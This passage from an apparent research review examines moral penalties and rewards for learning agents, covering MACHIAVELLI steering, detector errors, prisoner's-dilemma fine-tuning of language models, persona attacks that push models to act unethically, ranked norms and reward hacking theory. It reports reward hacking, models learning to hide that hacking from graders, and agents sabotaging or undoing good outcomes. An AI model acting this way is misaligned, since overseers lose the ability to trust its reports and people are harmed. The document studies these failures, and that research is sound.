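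The rows with perfect labels use the games' own labels in place of the classifier, which separates the effect of label quality from the effect of penalty size. With perfect labels, a penalty of 0.5 left less harm (1.26) than a penalty twenty times as large did with the classifier (1.90). So the agent's main problem was the classifier's mistakes, and a much better language model could close a large part of the gap between 1.90 and 0.13. The remaining 0.13 comes from situations in which every available command was immoral.

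Leaving out the threshold worsened the results in both columns. With the raw score, a harmless command that scores 0.25 loses 2 more points of Q-value than one that scores 0.05, so small classifier errors change which harmless actions the agent prefers.

The well-being model is the closest of these to the penalty this report began with. It estimates how pleasant a described situation is, and the program flagged commands that scored very low. It was worse than the moral classifier at identifying immoral commands (59.4% on the same pairwise test), and overall immorality with it was higher, at 2.44. But for degree 3 actions alone, such as murder and torture, immorality was 0.040 per episode, compared with 0.054 for the moral classifier, a reduction of 26% (the paper's text gives 34%). This fits a model of well-being, which should respond most strongly to the gravest harms and may miss minor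 wrongs such as trespassing. But the difference is only 0.014 per episode, and grave harms were rare with either model, so this is at most weak evidence that the well-being model is better at preventing them.

The agents also gave up almost no points, but they earned less than 4% of those available. An agent that makes so little progress rarely has to choose between progress and morality. The expert walkthroughs earned all the points, with an average immorality of 14.12, and contained few unnecessary immoral actions. A more capable agent would face many more real conflicts, so the result doesn't show that it could behave well without losing points.

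### MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, made that conflict easier to study. It contains 134 text games in which the player picks from a short list of actions in each scene. Labels record deception, killing, theft and other wrongs, along with gains in power. They also record *disutility*, the number of steps on which the agent lowers other characters' well-being, regardless of how severe the harm is.

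Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared two ways of using classifiers in ten of these games. They picked the games for their wide range of ethical violations and trained a separate agent for each. They scaled disutility so that random play scores 100, and they reported points as a percentage of the maximum.

During one agent's training, classifiers for immorality, disutility and power-seeking checked each action, and the program penalized flagged actions by lowering their Q-values. This method, called policy shaping, left the game's reward unchanged, so the comparison doesn't test a penalty on the reward.

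The other method corrects a finished agent. The program turns the agent's Q-values into probabilities, with higher values getting a larger share. It does the same with a classifier's scores, so that actions that look less harmful get a larger share, and mixes the two:

P(a) = (1 − m) · P_agent(a) + m · P_classifier(a)

The mixing share m ranges from 0, where the agent alone determines the choice, to 1, where the classifier alone does. "Half strength" in the table means m = 0.5.

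| Agent | Disutility | Points | Disutility of a coin-toss agent with the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 100 | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points only | 176.6 | 29.7 | 177 |
| Penalty during training | 106.3 | 27.7 | 168 |
| Correction after training, half strength | 102.5 | 15.6 | 116 |
| Correction after training, full strength | 96.4 | 11.9 | 100 |

The last column checks the results against a hypothetical agent that tosses a weighted coin before each game to decide whether to play randomly or like the agent trained for points. This agent has no moral knowledge, but its disutility falls as it plays randomly more often, because random play harms fewer characters than skilled play. A moral signal should produce lower disutility than this agent at the same number of points.

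The penalty during training did far better, removing most of the extra harm while lowering the score by only 2 points. The correction at half strength beat the coin toss by about 13 but lost nearly half the points. At full strength, it scored about as many points as random play and did almost as much harm. An agent that used perfect labels to minimise violations reduced disutility to 66.4, so the games did offer less harmful choices.

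Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their correction outperforms the penalty applied during training, although elsewhere they call the two comparable. The violation scores alone give some support to the conclusion that the correction is better. At half strength, deception scored 78.9 with the correction and 98.4 with the penalty, and intending harm scored 75.3 and 113.8. But each score for the correction comes from a different agent, steered against only that type of violation, while the scores for the penalty all come from a single agent.

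The claim fails once points count too. With m = 0.4, the corrected agent had a disutility of 106.9, almost the same as the 106.3 of the agent trained with the penalty, but it earned 16.7 points, compared with 27.7. If retraining is possible, applying the penalty during training is clearly the better choice on disutility. The correction is useful when retraining is too expensive, or when different users want different standards from the same agent.

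Another of their experiments casts doubt on why the correction works. They reversed the classifiers, so that the mixture favoured harmful actions:

| Mixing share | Disutility, steered away from harm | Disutility, steered towards harm | Points, away | Points, towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 176.6 | 176.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| 0.2 | 117.9 | 112.3 | 19.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.4 | 106.9 | 115.7 | 16.7 | 17.1 |
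| 0.6 | 102.4 | 112.1 | 14.9 | 15.6 |
| 0.8 | 97.8 | 114.6 | 13.0 | 14.4 |

At a share of 0.2, steering the agent towards harm reduced disutility slightly more than steering it away from harm. Most of the reduction at that share must therefore come from the mixing itself, which disrupts the agent's plans. Suppose a profitable raid takes ten correct choices in a row, with two options each time. If the agent chooses randomly a fifth of the time, it gets each step right 90% of the time and completes the raid in only 35% of games. It then earns fewer points and hurts fewer people, however the classifier scores raids. The direction of steering matters more at higher shares, where it makes a difference of 9 to 17.

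A deduction with a threshold avoids much of this disruption because it leaves the agent's ranking of actions unchanged when none is flagged. Mixing changes the action probabilities in every scene. For example, if the agent would make a harmless, useful move 90% of the time, and the classifier scores that move and one alternative equally, half-strength mixing lowers the move's probability to 70%.

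Disutility also varied widely between games. For the agent trained for points, the standard deviation across the ten games was 152, nearly as large as the mean of 177. A few games in which cruel actions earn many points probably account for much of the average.

### One harm in place of another

Reducing one kind of harm can increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that the steered agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. They suggest that this reflects how the games are written, because scenes often offer a milder wrong, such as lying to a guard, as the alternative to a worse one, such as killing him.

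This is a correlation across agents, so it doesn't show how many lies replaced each killing. Killing, stealing and gaining power, however, tended to rise and fall together, so an agent steered away from one may improve on the others without any further penalty.

Whether the exchange is bad depends on what the designer measures. Replacing a murder with a lie lowers the total from 3 to 1 on the Jiminy Cricket scale but leaves a simple count of violations unchanged. A report that covers only killing would show an improvement and omit the lies. A penalty on total well-being handles such exchanges better than a list of separate bans, provided the classifier can measure how much worse one harm is than the other.

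### What detector errors do to the weight

Mujtaba and colleagues report that the MACHIAVELLI disutility classifier caught 91% of harmful choices, but their other figures imply that only about one flag in eight was correct, because harmful choices are rare in the games. Out of every 1,000 choices, about 19 are harmful, and the classifier flags 17 of them. It also flags 12% of the other 981, which is about 120 false alarms.

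The training data contributed to the false alarms because it contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless choices. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because they consider missing a harm the greater risk. But false alarms can also weaken a penalty's protection, because even a careful agent then receives penalties for harmless choices.

The garden shows how. Suppose a detector catches 70% of crossings and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, and each flag costs 20λ. The short route has 4 steps, one of which is the crossing, while the long route has 8 harmless steps. The expected number of flags is

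short route: 0.7 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.85

long route: 8 × 0.05 = 0.4

The robot takes the long route when

−8 − 20λ × 0.4 > −4 − 20λ × 0.85

which simplifies to 9λ > 4, or λ > 0.44. With a perfect detector, the switching weight was 0.2. For any rate f of false flags, the same calculation gives

λ > 0.2 / (0.7 − 5f)

The 5 comes from the five extra harmless steps the long route has compared with the short one, each of which could trigger a false alarm.

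| Harmless steps wrongly flagged | Smallest weight that protects the garden |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 1.00 |
| 13% | 4.00 |
| 14% or more | None |

At 14%, both routes collect 1.12 flags on average, so the penalty cancels out and the robot takes the shorter route. Above 14%, the long route collects more flags than the short one, and raising λ gives the robot a stronger incentive to walk across the flowers. A designer who sees the robot do this might well raise λ again.

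This condition is stricter than the usual one for a noisy signal. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that learn to write code from a checker that is sometimes wrong. In its analysis, learning goes in the right direction as long as the checker accepts good answers more often than bad ones. Learning stalls when the two rates are equal and reverses when bad answers pass more often. The garden detector that flags 14% of harmless steps easily passes an equivalent test, since it flags 70% of crossings. It still fails because it gives a verdict on every step, rather than one per answer as the code checker does, and the harmless route has more steps.

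Wrongly flagging fewer harmless steps can be a better improvement than catching more harm. A stricter threshold that caught only half of the crossings but wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps would also need a weight of 0.44. The MACHIAVELLI disutility classifier, which catches 91% of harm and wrongly flags 12% of harmless steps, would need a weight of roughly 0.65 in this garden. If the detour had eight or more extra harmless steps instead of five, no weight would work with that classifier.

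These calculations treat each flag as an independent random event, but a real classifier usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its mistakes repeat. If it misses the crossing in a particular garden, it will keep missing it, and no value of λ will protect the flowers. If it flags the crossing but also flags one harmless step on the detour, perhaps because the robot passes a shop called "The Slaughtered Lamb", both routes incur a penalty of 20λ and the robot crosses the garden whatever the value of λ.

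An agent can also learn to exploit repeated mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers and found that random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongful approvals that a model can learn to trigger may stop it from improving or make it collapse.

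## Moral rewards in social dilemmas and language-model agents

The neighbour in the garden example behaves the same way whether the delivery robot tramples her flowers or walks around them. Other people and other learning agents react to how they are treated, and some will take advantage of an agent that avoids harming them. Game theorists study this problem with *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off if everyone does.

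### The prisoner's dilemma

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, an agent and its partner choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows one common set of payoffs, with the agent's first and its partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever its partner does, the agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, and the partner earns 3 less. If both players defect, they earn 1 each instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating.

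In the *iterated* version, the same players meet round after round and remember earlier moves. The well-known strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An agent that defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, when its partner retaliates. A selfish agent therefore cooperates with tit-for-tat whenever 3γ > 1, or when the discount factor γ is above 1/3, so this cooperation doesn't show that an agent gives any weight to its partner's well-being.

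### How a moral reward changes the best reply

The next table shows the agent's reward in a single round under five reward functions. Each cell gives the reward for cooperating, then for defecting.

| Reward | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 3, 4 | 0, 1 | Always defect |
| Joint payoff | 6, 4 | 4, 2 | Always cooperate |
| Own payoff, minus 3 for betraying a cooperator | 3, 1 | 0, 1 | Copy the partner |
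| The charge for betrayal alone | 0, −3 | 0, 0 | Cooperate with a cooperator, otherwise either |
| Payoff of whoever is worse off | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | Copy the partner |

The joint payoff is the prisoner's dilemma version of a well-being term with a caring coefficient of 1. An agent rewarded this way cooperates even with a partner who always defects, so the agent earns 0 in every round and the partner earns 4.

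A smaller caring coefficient α doesn't solve this. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3, whatever the partner does, so it is worthwhile whenever 3α > 1. Below α = 1/3 the agent always defects, and above 1/3 it always cooperates, so anyone can exploit it. No value of α makes it cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. In games where the cost or benefit of cooperating depends on the partner's move, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator can differ from the threshold for cooperating with a defector.

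The best replies in the table assume that the partner's behaviour is fixed, but the partner may be learning too. A selfish partner learns to defect against an agent that always cooperates, which keeps the pair's total at 4 per round. Someone who cares only about total well-being might accept this exploitation, because mutual defection would earn the pair only 2. But if the agent answers defection with defection, a patient partner learns to cooperate, and the total rises to 6. The joint-payoff agent could in principle discover this if it retaliated for long enough to see its partner change.

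The penalty for betrayal avoids the problem because it protects only partners who cooperate. Any penalty above 1 outweighs the gain from betraying a cooperator. The reward must also include the agent's own payoff, since the penalty alone gives the agent no reason to defend itself. Rewarding the worse-off player's payoff has the same effect as the penalty, because an exploited agent is itself the worse-off player. Rewarding equal payoffs would be a poor substitute, since payoffs are equal under both mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

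*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but may also have made them easier for self-interested agents to exploit.

### Fine-tuning a language model on moral rewards

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, discuss experiments that gave simple learning agents moral rewards in social dilemmas, with each reward encoding a classical moral theory. They present the method as a compromise between writing fixed rules and letting a system absorb values implicitly from data. The designer states the moral principle explicitly in the reward, and the agent learns how to act on it.

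Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then applied the idea to a language model in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma by naming one of two actions. After each batch of play, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted a small set of added weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely.

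They compared four rewards:

- the model's own game payoff
- the joint payoff, which they call utilitarian
- a charge of 3 for defecting against a partner who cooperated in the previous round, which they call deontological
- the game payoff and the charge together

Training on the game payoff produced a selfish strategy, and moral rewards could teach the model to cooperate. Moral training could also make a selfish model unlearn its strategy, which matters because a developer may discover the selfishness only after training for a task. This suggests that a later round of training on task reward alone could also undo the moral training, though Tennant and colleagues did not set out to test that.

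The trained models next played four other two-player games, including the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating brings the highest reward only if both players do it. Some of the moral strategies carried over. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training was so long, and the test games so similar to the training game, that this transfer is hard to count as proof of general moral learning.

Another test by Tennant and colleagues gives a more specific reason for doubt. They swapped the labels of the two actions, so that the word that had meant "cooperate" now meant "defect". The trained agents kept choosing the word that training had rewarded, whereas a model that had learned to avoid betraying its partner would have switched words. The models had therefore learned, at least in part, to print a particular word. That habit would look like moral transfer in any new game that gives the cooperative move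 a familiar label or position.

A developer could also skip the reward and show the model examples of the right choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI. It uses formulas from economics to generate two sets of example decisions in a prisoner's dilemma where the players move in turn, one from a purely self-interested player and one from a morally motivated player. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but someone must be able to compute the right choice in advance, whereas a moral reward only requires scoring the choices the model makes.

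### Sanctions based on the worst-off

Moral rewards can also shape the habits of a whole group. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, build on the philosopher John Rawls's principle of *maximin*, making the worst-off as well off as possible. They put four learning agents on a grid where berries grow. An agent can move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and it picks up any berry in its square. Each agent loses health at every step and dies when its health runs out. An agent's well-being is how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries.

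The agents start with unequal opportunities. In one version, short agents can see only the berries on the ground, and tall agents can see only those in trees. In the other, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others.

The program compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. The general rule adds a fixed amount to the agent's reward if this minimum has risen and subtracts the same amount if it has fallen. The experiment uses a stricter rule that penalises failing to help as well as causing harm. An agent gets 0.4 for raising the minimum and loses 0.4 if it could have raised it but did something else.

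Woodgate and colleagues compared these agents with a group without the sanction in 2,000 test episodes of up to 50 steps. Both groups also received a reward of 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. The table shows average results for the allotments. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one agent has everything.

| Measure | No sanction | Worst-off sanction |
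|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten by the agent who ate least | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Berries eaten in total | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Length of episode, in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The worst-off gained 3.64 and the group gained 8.30, so the improvement didn't come from making the others poorer. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the difference in survival time was tiny. The main effect was on how much health and food the agents had in reserve, and who had it. The agents with the sanction also more often learned shared habits of helping. In one such habit, an agent with high health and a moderate supply of berries throws a berry when a neighbour is doing badly.

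Lower food rewards may explain some of this. To stop the sanctioned agents from simply earning more reward, Woodgate and colleagues cut their rewards for foraging and eating from 1.0 to 0.8 but left the reward for throwing at 0.5. Throwing a berry was therefore worth 62.5% as much as eating one for the sanctioned agents, compared with 50% for the others. A control group with the lower food rewards and no sanction would show how much this change contributed.

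The sanction is also the same size whether an agent saves its neighbour from starvation or adds one step to the neighbour's life, and it ignores harm to everyone except the worst-off. It does not protect the group from freeloaders either. An agent that never foraged would soon have the lowest well-being, and the others would then earn reward for feeding it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a worst-off reward stops exploitation because the victim is worse off than the exploiter, but here the freeloader is the worst-off. All four agents in each test group had the same kind of reward, so the experiment could not show what happens when a selfish agent joins.

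### Rewarding moral acts or moral reasoning

Unlike the berry gatherers, language-model agents can be told to act as someone else. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, tests whether moral training survives instructions to adopt a *persona*, a character with its own views and goals. Such instructions could reach an agent through a web page it reads or the output of another program. Singh uses the strongest form, putting the instructions in the system message, which a model receives before a task as its standing instructions.

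Singh used PPO to train models on the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat partner. Both groups of models received the game payoff. One group also received a reward for moral acts, in the style of Tennant and colleagues, and the other a reward for moral reasoning. A separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the reasoning up to 4 points based on its quality, its fit with a duty-based ethic and its support for the chosen action. It deducted points for attempts to game the score. Singh did not check these scores against human judgement.

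In the test, the models read short stories about matters such as corruption and whistleblowing and chose one of four actions. Each action had a score from 0 to 1 for harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness. The average was the model's *ethical score*, with lower numbers better. Five personas then urged the model to behave badly. One appealed to practical results, one claimed scientific authority, one was a scheming character from fiction, one posed as an official instruction to ignore ethics, and one claimed that choices that seem immoral are the moral ones.

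The main experiment used Gemma-2-27B, with 205 stories and five training runs per condition. A quarter of the training episodes included a persona, but none used the named fictional characters from the test. Two control groups received random numbers as their reward, and the table shows the one whose training also included personas.

| Reward during training | No persona | Average rise with a persona | Score with the fictional schemer |
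|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random numbers | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Moral acts | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

Both moral rewards made the model much harder to corrupt. The random reward did not, so practice with personas alone can't explain the result. After playing a simple two-move game, the model also made better choices in written stories on other subjects. This is a larger change of setting than moving from one matrix game to another, and it answers part of the objection in *MoralReason*.

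The advantage of rewarding reasoning over rewarding acts is less certain. It was 0.015 in this experiment, and in an earlier test with 30 stories and no personas during training, the two groups were almost identical, at 0.031 and 0.032. Rewarding acts did slightly better with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and rewarding reasoning did slightly better with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the ranges of uncertainty overlapped in both cases. Singh also did not include a control group rewarded for clear reasoning about something other than morality, which would show whether the moral content of the judge's scores mattered or whether any reward for careful reasoning would have helped.

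The result for moral acts is puzzling because the moral reward applied in only 10 of 3,040 samples. The 27-billion-parameter model already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so there was almost nothing to correct. Yet in the test with 30 stories, the model trained on moral acts resisted the personas far better than one trained on the game payoff alone, whose average rise was 0.153. Singh suggests that even very rare rewards might push the training in a consistent direction. Equally rare rewards with no moral content might do the same, but Singh did not test them, so this is weak evidence that penalizing betrayal teaches a model anything about it.

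The fictional schemer remained effective against every model. Moral training did not protect the 9-billion-parameter model from it. After moral training, a generic fictional villain had almost no effect on the larger model, but named characters from a well-known television series still affected it. The training data presumably includes a great deal about how those characters behave, so a name may give the model more detailed instructions than a description. Telling the model in advance to reject unethical personas improved the larger model's score with the fictional schemer by only 1% to 14%, and it made several other results worse.

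Training with either moral reward also lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 200 questions from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, from 78% to about 67%. The trained models gave readable answers, so the drop came from changed judgements. A model can evidently become more reluctant to choose harmful actions while agreeing less often with people about which actions are wrong.

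Singh also looked for the effect of the training inside the model. He took the average difference between the internal activity of the trained and untrained models at one layer, and added it to the untrained model as it read each story. This reduced the average rise under the personas from 0.173 to 0.054 without training that model. He describes the fictional schemer as the exception because its score fell by only 29%, but moral training itself had also helped less against that persona. Adding the difference recovered about 73% of the gain from training for the schemer, compared with 64% for the persona that appealed to practical results. The training seems to have produced a fairly simple internal shift that makes the model more resistant to all five personas, though not equally.

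Rewarding what a model writes about its reasons also risks teaching it to hide bad behavior. Singh cites research in which training pressure on a model's written reasoning taught it to hide its reward hacking instead of stopping. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it does not show graders the model's reasoning.

### Compliance and character

A critic could accept all these results and still say that the agents are only obeying. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, draw on virtue ethics, which judges character before individual acts. They want agents with stable dispositions, such as honesty, that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change. They argue that methods based on rules and constraints can guarantee compliance but don't form lasting habits, and that these methods struggle in ambiguous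 or new situations. They also object that moral rewards combine many values into one number, which hides the trade-offs between the values and encourages agents to pursue the number instead.

The first complaint fits policy shaping, which works only while its classifier is running. People often extend it to penalties in general, but it fits reward penalties much less well because they change the policy itself. Once training ends, the penalty no longer applies, and any restraint that remains is a disposition in the ordinary sense of the word. It is unclear how well that disposition holds up when conditions change.

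Ghasemi and Crowley propose two tests. A *partner swap* gives the agent new companions, and an *incentive flip* changes which behaviour is rewarded. The results of a partner swap need careful interpretation. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained on the joint payoff cooperates with everyone, so its behaviour stays the same after a swap, but a defector can exploit it indefinitely. An agent that has learned not to betray cooperators behaves differently with each partner while following the same principle. A test that counted only how often an agent cooperates would rank the first agent above the second.

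The experimental evidence is mixed. The language models that kept printing the same word after Tennant and colleagues swapped its meaning had learned the wrong habit. They repeated the word even though its effect on the partner had changed, which is close to what the critique predicts. Singh's results support the opposite view, because the models mostly kept to their training despite receiving no reward during the stories and facing direct pressure to behave badly. Their dispositions were real but gave way in response to certain fictional characters.

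Part of the difference may come from model size, because Tennant and colleagues used a model with 2 billion parameters and Singh's clearest results come from one with 27 billion. The label swap would be easy to repeat on the larger model. Any such test needs many samples and several wordings, because an agent with inconsistent verdicts could pass a single trial by luck. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reviews earlier findings that language models' verdicts on moral dilemmas typically vary from one sample to the next, and that superficial changes to the text make them even less stable.

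The remedies that Ghasemi and Crowley suggest include learning from the example of other agents and keeping several moral goals separate instead of adding them up. Another starts from a *virtue prior*, a rough model of how a virtuous agent would act. The agent then learns to maximise

expected reward − λ · L

where L measures how far its action probabilities differ from those of the prior. In an earlier test by other researchers, in a role-playing game about honesty, the agent chose the honest action more often as λ increased. This may be a good way to train an agent, but it is still a weighted penalty. It replaces an estimate of harm with distance from a model of good conduct, and it leaves the designer with the old problem of choosing λ. It can also preserve the prior's mistakes, since the penalty would discourage an agent from acting better than its model. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge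 that standard reinforcement learning may force all ethical guidance back into one number. They present a research programme and no experiments, so there is not yet any evidence that their approach produces more durable behaviour than a moral reward does.

### Ranked moral norms

Their complaint about hidden trade-offs is easier to test. A designer can state openly which norm comes first when two conflict. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem to test how learning agents handle such rankings.

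In one of them, an agent is on its way to a goal while a trolley heads towards five people. It can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three people, or push one bystander onto the track and save everyone else. Two norms apply: avoid personally harming anyone, and minimise the number of deaths. Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall *morality metric* is a weighted average. The weights ensure that even a small improvement on a higher norm counts for more than perfect conduct on all the norms below it. Starting from a weight of 1 for the lowest norm, each higher weight is

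(sum of all the lower weights + 1) / β

where β is the smallest difference in score that the designer considers significant. With β = 0.01, two norms have weights of 200 and 1. A third would have a weight of 20,200.

Working through the example gives these overall scores:

| Action | Deaths | Avoiding personal harm ranks first | Minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
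| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Both rankings produce a clear winner, and the value judgement behind it is easy to see. But when avoiding personal harm is ranked first, an agent that lets five people die scores 0.995, only 0.002 less than one that saves two of them. We can therefore infer almost nothing from a high score about how well an agent follows the lower-ranked norms.

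A learning agent has the same difficulty. Suppose that pulling the lever takes two extra steps, each of which reduces the task reward by 1 point, and that the designer rescales the moral cost to run from 0 to 1. Saving two people then lowers the moral cost by about 0.002, so the agent pulls the lever only if λ exceeds roughly 1,000. If minimising deaths ranks first, a λ of just over 5 is enough.

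Rosen and colleagues compared several training methods under four rankings of norms. Two of the rankings put reducing harm to people above reducing harm to animals, and animals above robots. The other two give priority to avoiding direct personal harm. In each pair, one ranking also includes a norm against harm to the agent itself. The table shows the average morality metric for three of the fourteen combinations of ranking and scenario.

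| Training method | Push or lever, personal harm first | Classic lever problem, fewest deaths | Seven-way lever problem, fewest deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.413 | 0.037 | 0.042 |
| Weighted penalty | 0.931 | 0.935 | 0.786 |
| Lagrangian limit | 0.347 | 0.024 | 0.042 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.704 | 0.890 | 0.470 |
| Random actions | 0.467 | 0.297 | 0.051 |

The plain weighted penalty, R_env − λ · cost, had the best score in all fourteen. Constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to keep average cost within a limit at every update, usually came second. The Lagrangian method did worse than random actions in thirteen of the fourteen.

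This looks very different from Craftax, where a Lagrangian limit and a fixed weight offered much the same trade-off. One possible reason is that trolley problems often have no harmless option. An agent then can't meet a limit set below the least harm possible, and a limit set above it gives the agent no reason to look for the least harmful action. In both cases, a penalty still gives it a reason to reduce harm. Rosen and colleagues also describe their weighted penalty as "expert reward shaping", so part of its lead may come from a carefully chosen weight. The scores also call for caution because, in one scenario involving self-sacrifice, a random agent scored 0.955, only slightly below the weighted penalty's 0.996.

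The weighted penalty and constrained policy optimisation did very well on the highest norms but often neglected the lower ones, a difference that appears in the separate scores for each norm but not in the overall metric. When the ranking included the agent's own safety at the bottom, these agents protected people and sacrificed themselves, while the agent trained only on the task did the opposite. Some of this follows from the ranking, because an agent that can save a person only by being hit by the trolley must break the lower norm to obey the higher one. But the tiny weights also give an agent little incentive to obey a lower norm even when it could satisfy both.

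A strict ranking of norms also can't represent a dilemma in which two duties are equally strong, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge. It allows no trade-offs between levels, so a slight reduction in the risk of breaking the first norm can outweigh any number of deaths under the second. And the cost signal penalizes violations of some norms only once per episode, so after an agent has pushed one person, the rule against pushing no longer discourages it from pushing another.

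## How hand-written penalties go wrong

The MoralityGym agent that can push a second person without further penalty has learned correctly from its reward, and the fault is in the designer's rule. Many hand-written penalties have similar gaps. Most studies of these gaps use small grid worlds, where researchers can easily trace a failure to its cause but can't easily tell how often it would happen elsewhere.

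### When a partial list of harms is safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for such gaps. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the reward the designer wrote, and J₂(π) its expected return under the reward the designer really wants. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

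Switching from π to π′ then looks like progress during training but makes the true result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

In their example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the robot can't raise its score in a way that leaves the owner worse off. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because if the robot cleans just the attic instead of the other two rooms, its score rises from 0 to 1 while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

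The answer can change when a policy is allowed to choose at random. Suppose the delivery robot has a third route, also 8 steps long, that passes the tenant's bedroom and wakes her, a loss of 6. The penalty weight is 1, and the designer's penalty covers the neighbour but not the tenant.

| Policy | Written reward | Reward with the tenant included |
|---|---|---|
| Always through the garden | −24 | −24 |
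| Always past the bedroom | −8 | −14 |
| Always the long route | −8 | −8 |
| Long route 90% of the time, garden 10% | −9.6 | −9.6 |

No two of the first three policies swap order between the columns, but the last policy and the bedroom route do. The last policy scores lower than the bedroom route on the written reward and higher once the tenant's well-being is counted. A robot that starts with this mixture can therefore raise its written reward by waking the tenant on every delivery.

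Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot can vary its action probabilities freely, there are always two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order, unless the rewards rank all policies identically or one of them scores every policy the same. This holds even among only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It follows from the fact that expected return is a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

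A penalty that lists only some harms is therefore hackable unless the missing harms make no difference to how any two policies compare. For a fixed, finite set of policies, there is always some unhackable reward that doesn't just copy the true ranking, but the designer's penalty may not be one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

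Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts disagreements of any size, including those over policies that no agent would ever find. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its reward gives no credit for doing so. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. In earlier experiments that they cite, training on hand-made proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

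They advise training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before anyone deploys it. This is sensible, but the validation also needs to measure harms that the penalty leaves out, because a designer who forgot the tenant when writing the penalty may well forget her again when writing the test.

### Stopping others and undoing good

Even a complete list of harms needs a baseline, and a bad one can lead the agent to act against the people it should protect. Suppose the neighbour is about to drive to the dentist, which will lower her well-being from 10 to 6 for the afternoon. If the baseline is the starting state and λ is 1, the robot receives a penalty of 4 for a drop it didn't cause. It can avoid most of this penalty by parking in front of her car, if being stuck at home would lower her well-being much less than the dentist would.

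In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested for this with a grid world called Sushi. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt makes the trip neither faster nor slower. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalized for losing future possibilities knocked the dish off the belt, because the diner eating it would be a permanent change. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

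A smaller weight would not have helped. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one that performed best. Taking the dish added no steps to the agent's path, so even a tiny penalty was enough to make taking it worthwhile.

The inaction baseline, which compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing all episode, solved the problem in Sushi but caused another. In the Vase world, the agent earns a reward of 50 for lifting a vase off a belt that is carrying it towards destruction. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. With most versions of the penalty, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to be destroyed. The stepwise baseline, which compares the world with how it would be without the agent's latest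 action, removed this incentive.

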